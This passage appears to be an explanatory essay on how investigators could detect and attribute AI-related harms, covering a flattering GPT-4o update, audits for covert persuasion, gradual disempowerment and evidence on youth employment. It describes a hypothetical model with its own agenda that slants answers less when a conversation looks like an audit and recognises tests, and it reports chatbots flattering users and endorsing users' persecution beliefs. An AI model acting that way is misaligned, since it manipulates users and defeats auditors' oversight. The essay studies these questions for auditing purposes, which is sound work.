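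A researcher could estimate the effect on users by comparing them with people who used another company's chatbot over the same days. Suppose the share of ChatGPT users who planned to quit their jobs rose from 10% to 13%, while the share among the other company's users rose from 10% to 11%. The estimated effect would be (13 − 10) − (11 − 10) = 2 percentage points. This assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the update. The estimate would have more support if the gap stopped growing once OpenAI withdrew the update, although some people might already have resigned.

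The update lasted only a few days, so few surveys would have asked the right people the right question in time. OpenAI had better data from before the release, when it tried the new version on a small share of users and compared them with the rest. Those users seemed to like the new version, but approval is a poor measure of harm from flattery because people usually enjoy being flattered. A follow-up survey of the same users' beliefs and decisions would have been far more informative.

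There is good evidence that a version change can affect persuasion. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o that were the same size and differed only in their later training. The August 2024 version moved opinion by 8.62 points and the March 2025 version by 11.76, about 36% more. Both had instructions to persuade, so the result reflects their ability to persuade, not their inclination to. A record that lists only "GPT-4o" is therefore not precise enough for an investigator.

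### Agenda, flattery or instruction

If a chatbot's replies favour one side, the slant could come from an operator's instruction, flattery learned in training, an accidental bias in the training data, or an aim of the model's own. Velez and colleagues argue that outsiders could detect covert persuasion by auditing replies, because the persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes. Auditors could also narrow down the cause by changing one part of the conversation at a time.

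| Explanation | Effect of reversing the user's stated opinion | Effect of removing the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | The slant reverses | Little change |
| Operator's instruction in the system prompt | Depends on the instruction | The slant disappears |
| Accidental bias from training | Little change | Little change |
| The model's own agenda | Probably little change | Probably little change |

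For example, auditors could ask 1,000 questions about a tax twice, once as a supporter of the tax and once as an opponent. If 70% of the replies to supporters favoured the tax and 30% of the replies to opponents did, the model would be flattering both. If the figure was 70% for both, the model would be slanted towards the tax whoever asked. Auditors who only averaged the replies could miss persuasion like the stealth chatbot's. It argued against whatever each user believed, so its arguments would roughly cancel out across an evenly divided group.

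An operator's instruction is the easiest explanation to confirm. xAI, for example, traced Grok's remarks about South Africa to a changed system prompt. Outsiders usually cannot remove a consumer chatbot's system prompt, and the version they reach through a developer interface may not have the same one. If the company had deliberately trained the slant into the model, removing the prompt would make no difference, and the best evidence would be the company's training data and internal messages.

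Accidental bias and an agenda are the hardest to tell apart, because both produce a steady slant. A bias absorbed from training data should appear whether or not the conversation looks like an audit. A model with an agenda might slant its answers less when the conversation looked like an audit, and more when a user was about to make a decision that affected its goal, such as voting on AI regulation. Researchers could test for this by varying those details and rerunning the conversation many times. Finding this pattern would be fairly strong evidence of an agenda, but its absence would be weaker evidence against one, since the model might recognise the tests.

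## Gradual disempowerment as harm without a single event or author

People might lose their influence over the economy and the state even if auditors established that no AI model had an agenda. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen through many small decisions to use AI, without any coordinated attempt by AI systems to gain power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that involves many agents and no single defining event.

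The argument starts with why institutions serve people. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' need for people may matter more, though it is less visible. Firms need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers and officials, and even a dictator needs people to staff the security forces, who can refuse orders. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote, pay for work had made up around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending made up around 70%.

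If AI did most of this work, institutions would have much less reason to keep people prosperous and educated. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. In what they call relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps richer than today, but decide less and less. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get necessities, for example because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think disempowerment could become permanent and might end in human extinction.

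### From an insurer to a public consultation

Here is one way a firm's decision could contribute to a weaker public voice.

| Decision | Reason for it | What the AI model does |
|---|---|---|
| An insurer gives its claims work to AI and stops replacing staff who leave | Its rivals have lower costs | Settles claims correctly |
| Other firms do the same, and a college closes its insurance course | Few graduates of the course find jobs | Forecasts demand for the course accurately |
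| The government shifts from taxing wages to taxing AI profits | Wages are shrinking and AI profits are growing | Calculates the tax correctly |
| The government cuts adult education and offers data centres cheap land | It now depends on their taxes | Reports accurately which policy raises more money |
| Officials approve a new data centre despite 40,000 objections | They need the revenue more than the objectors' support | Summarises the objections fairly |

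The objectors can still vote and protest, but a strike puts little pressure on a government that no longer needs their work. Every model did what its user intended, so its logs would show nothing wrong. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that institutions can drift away from human interests even while each AI system follows its instructions.

An investigator could not say who caused the harm. An insurer's decision to automate its claims work would not be a but-for cause, because its rivals would have automated theirs anyway, and the same is true of each rival. There would also be no specific date on which the public lost its influence, so nobody would know which logs to keep.

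### Whether this counts as misalignment

The insurer example involves no misalignment if the word means that a model's aims differ from what its developer or user intends. The failure is economic and political, like pollution from a thousand factories that each obey their permits. Kulveit and colleagues would still say that the government has become misaligned, although its software has not, because they apply the word to economies, cultures and states as well as to AI systems. They consider a system aligned to the extent that it satisfies what people want.

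The narrower definition is more useful for investigating a harm because it implies that rerunning the models or reading their chains of thought would not find a culprit. The broader definition is useful for warning developers that making every model obey its user would not prevent gradual disempowerment. The argument does not depend on any model being misaligned, though a misaligned model could make things worse, for instance by flattering officials who rely on it.

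### Whether people would stop it

Kulveit and colleagues argue that noticing a loss of influence may not be enough for voters to stop it, even though they could demand limits on AI as earlier generations demanded factory laws. Companies that profit from AI can spend some of the profit on lobbying, and a country that limits AI may fall behind one that doesn't. Some remedies also replace one loss of influence with another. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would have money but less power over the state, which would have more power over them.

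These replies show only that a correction would be difficult, and even Kulveit and colleagues believe that people can still intervene. Timing probably matters a great deal, because people will have more bargaining power while employers still need them. The workers who won factory laws could shut the factories by walking out.

Aligned AI might also help people defend themselves. A personal AI adviser could read every bill in parliament, explain how each one would affect its user and negotiate with other people's advisers. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates of this kind. But the insurer and the government would have aligned AI too, and probably more of it. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI will help people organise faster than it makes them unnecessary, and nobody has good evidence on that yet.

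Critics can also object that almost any future would fit the theory. Widespread poverty would support it, but so would prosperity, since Kulveit and colleagues think economic growth could mask a loss of influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two gradual scenarios, points out that such accounts combine uninterrupted progress in AI with a gradual loss of human power. These two claims need separate evidence, because AI's very rapid progress in 2026 doesn't show that people have lost influence.

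Individual steps of the argument are much easier to test than its prediction of permanent disempowerment, because by the time that prediction was confirmed, it would be too late to act. If governments listen to people because they need their taxes, governments with large oil revenues should listen less. Political scientists disagree about whether they do. Norway stayed a democracy after it found oil, and Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reported in 2011 that reliance on natural resources does not generally promote dictatorship in the long run. This is evidence against the tax step taken alone, though oil states still needed people for most other work.

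### Why economists disagree about young workers

The best data are on the first step, in which employers need fewer people. Economists commonly estimate how much of each occupation's work AI could do, which they call its exposure to AI, and compare employment in more and less exposed occupations. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes several studies of this kind.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the American payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if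 it had kept pace with the rest (89/110 ≈ 0.81).

Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. The gap among young workers came mainly from reduced hiring rather than more people leaving.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, not causal. The two groups of occupations had diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap is smaller when the analysis accounts for education, and larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Two other findings support an AI explanation. The declines are concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace tasks instead of assisting with them, and the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. In January, Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued that an earlier version of these results had been wrongly attributed to AI.

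Remote work is a serious rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* describes a study by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler of 243 million hires in four English-speaking countries. AI exposure seemed to predict a fall in junior hiring, but the effect largely disappeared once they separated it from exposure to working from home. In the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the gap persisted when they controlled for remote work. The two influences are hard to separate because most jobs that AI can do are computer jobs, which people can also do from home. Few occupations are high on one measure and low on the other, so the result may depend on small choices in the analysis.

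*Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (Banque de France, October 2026), also reported a gap in hiring in France. According to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026), the study covered more than 1,500 occupations. Permanent hires of 21- to 29-year-olds had fallen by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed. But total employment did not differ significantly between firms that reported heavy use of AI and other firms.

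Statistics Canada's researchers were more doubtful that AI was responsible. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. Mehdi and Frenette, who wrote it, could not tell whether recent trends came from AI, the recovery from the pandemic, population changes, trade tensions with the United States or some combination. A later study by the agency reached a similar conclusion, according to MoneySense's headline, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

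These results conflict less than they seem to. The American study counts people in jobs, while the French one counts hires, and hiring can fall without any change in the number of jobs. Suppose a firm with 100 employees normally hires 20 people a year and loses 20. If it hires only 15 and 15 leave, it still has 100 employees, but five young people have missed out on a job. In France, contract terminations did fall along with hiring.

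The Canadian result partly reflects a general slump. CSLS's *The Weakest Link* attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in Canadian youth unemployment to weak hiring. When employers are cutting back everywhere, any added effect of AI is harder to see. There may still be one, because the Bank of Canada found that unemployed workers had more trouble finding jobs in occupations highly exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. But the bank measured the change from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so AI cannot explain all of it.

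Asking employers does not settle how AI has affected employment, because their answers can overstate or understate its effect. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), the French Treasury (DG Trésor) concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, and warns that firms sometimes use AI as a cover for redundancies they are making for other reasons. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* notes that almost 90% of Canadian firms that had adopted AI reported no change in employment, but a manager might not think to count a vacancy that the firm never advertised.

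### What a comparison group can show

A comparison group accounts for a recession that hits every occupation alike, but not for a change such as remote work, which might mainly affect jobs exposed to AI.

It can also exaggerate an effect if people move between the groups. Imagine 1,000 young workers in exposed jobs and 1,000 in other jobs. AI leads employers to cut 100 exposed jobs, and all 100 people find work in the other group. The exposed group now has 900 workers and the other has 1,100, so exposed employment is 18% lower than if it had kept pace with the other group. Yet AI removed only 10% of the exposed jobs, and nobody is out of work. Such moves may explain part of the American gap, since total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2%.

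If spending on data centres created jobs equally in every occupation, a comparison between occupations would miss them all. Such a comparison also can't identify which applicants would have found work without AI, or which model replaced them. Even perfect employment figures would leave most of the disempowerment argument untested, because they don't measure whether people who earn less from their work also have less influence over their government.

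### Dependence in ordinary conversations

People can also give up some of their own judgement to a chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai. It found severe forms of "disempowerment potential" in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, though the rates were substantially higher for personal subjects such as relationships and lifestyle. In some conversations, Claude endorsed a user's belief that others were persecuting them, or passed firm moral judgement on people it knew only from the user's account. In others, it wrote entire personal messages, which users appeared to send unchanged.

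A low rate can still involve many people. At one in 2,000, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 50,000 such conversations daily. Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential, so a company that trained its model to earn good ratings might encourage the problem. OpenAI suspects this happened with its flattering version of GPT-4o.

Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for disempowerment rather than actual harm. A conversation shows that a user asked Claude to write a message to a partner, but not whether the user later regretted sending it or would have written something similar alone. The sample also comes from one company's consumer product. They found that disempowerment potential had become more common over time, but the increase alone does not establish its cause, since the model may have changed or people may have begun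 to bring it more personal problems.

The study also addresses a different kind of disempowerment from the one in the insurer example, and either kind can occur without the other. People could run their private lives without AI while their government stopped depending on them, and someone who asks a chatbot about every text message may still vote and strike.

### Attributing a share of the risk

Climate scientists can attribute part of the risk of a heatwave to greenhouse gases without tracing it to any one company's emissions. A typical study works as follows:

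1. Researchers define the event, for example a summer above a certain average temperature.
2. They run a climate model many times under present conditions and estimate the probability of such a summer, *P*₁.
3. They repeat this without the greenhouse gases that people have added, which gives *P*₀.
4. They calculate the fraction of attributable risk, 1 − *P*₀/*P*₁.

If such a summer has a 4% chance now and would have a 1% chance without the emissions, the fraction is 1 − 0.01/0.04, or 75%. This is the formula for the probability of causation in toxic substance cases, with a simulated planet without the emissions as the unexposed group. Peter Stott and colleagues used the method in 2004 to conclude that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk of a heatwave like Europe's in 2003.

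Researchers can then divide the responsibility among emitters, because carbon dioxide mixes through the atmosphere, so a tonne has much the same effect wherever it came from. Under the simplest rule, a company responsible for 2% of the emissions would bear 2% of the 75%, or 1.5% of the risk.

All this requires a good model of the world without the emissions. Climate models are based on physics, and researchers can check them against weather records. Different causes also leave different patterns. Greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it, whereas a brighter sun would warm both.

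Nobody has a comparable model of society. There are no accepted equations for how a government would have treated its citizens without AI. Uses of AI also don't add up the way tonnes of carbon dioxide do. Drafting a law might take no more computation than drafting a wedding speech, but could affect far more people.

Researchers have partial substitutes. They can compare regions that adopt AI at different times, as long as some regions still use little of it and the effects don't spread between them. They can also look for distinctive patterns. For example, the American job declines are concentrated among young people in work that AI automates, and higher interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern.

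### What the proposed indicators would miss

Researchers could start measuring people's influence now so that they have a baseline later. Incident databases can't supply one because they record events. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, culture and politics. Each indicator would miss something, and they acknowledge that many of these systems have no outside reference point.

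| Proposed indicator | What it would miss |
|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP | Who makes the decisions. It can also fall for reasons other than AI |
| AI's share of GDP | Work by a company's own AI that has no separate price |
| Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | Managers who formally decide but approve whatever the AI recommends |
| Unsupervised spending by AI systems | Spending that a person supervises only in name |
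| Share of popular content created mainly by people | People who write to suit an AI recommendation system |
| Number and depth of relationships with AI | Whether those relationships change how people vote or spend |
| Complexity of legislation | Short laws that leave the details to an AI system |
| How far elections and other democratic processes affect outcomes | AI's influence on what voters want in the first place |

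The effect of democratic processes is closest to the harm itself, but it would be hard to interpret. Suppose government policy matches majority opinion on 60 of 100 issues in 2026 and on 50 of 100 in 2036. If the issues were independent, a change at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about 15% of the time. Even a real decline might come from a change of government or a new voting system rather than from AI. If the figure stayed at 60, that might be because AI had moved public opinion towards what the government already wanted.

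The evidence against AI would be stronger if the match fell first in the parts of government that adopted AI earliest, and fell furthest where officials seldom overruled AI. To find this pattern, researchers would need figures from before each department adopted AI, and departments that already use it may not have kept any.
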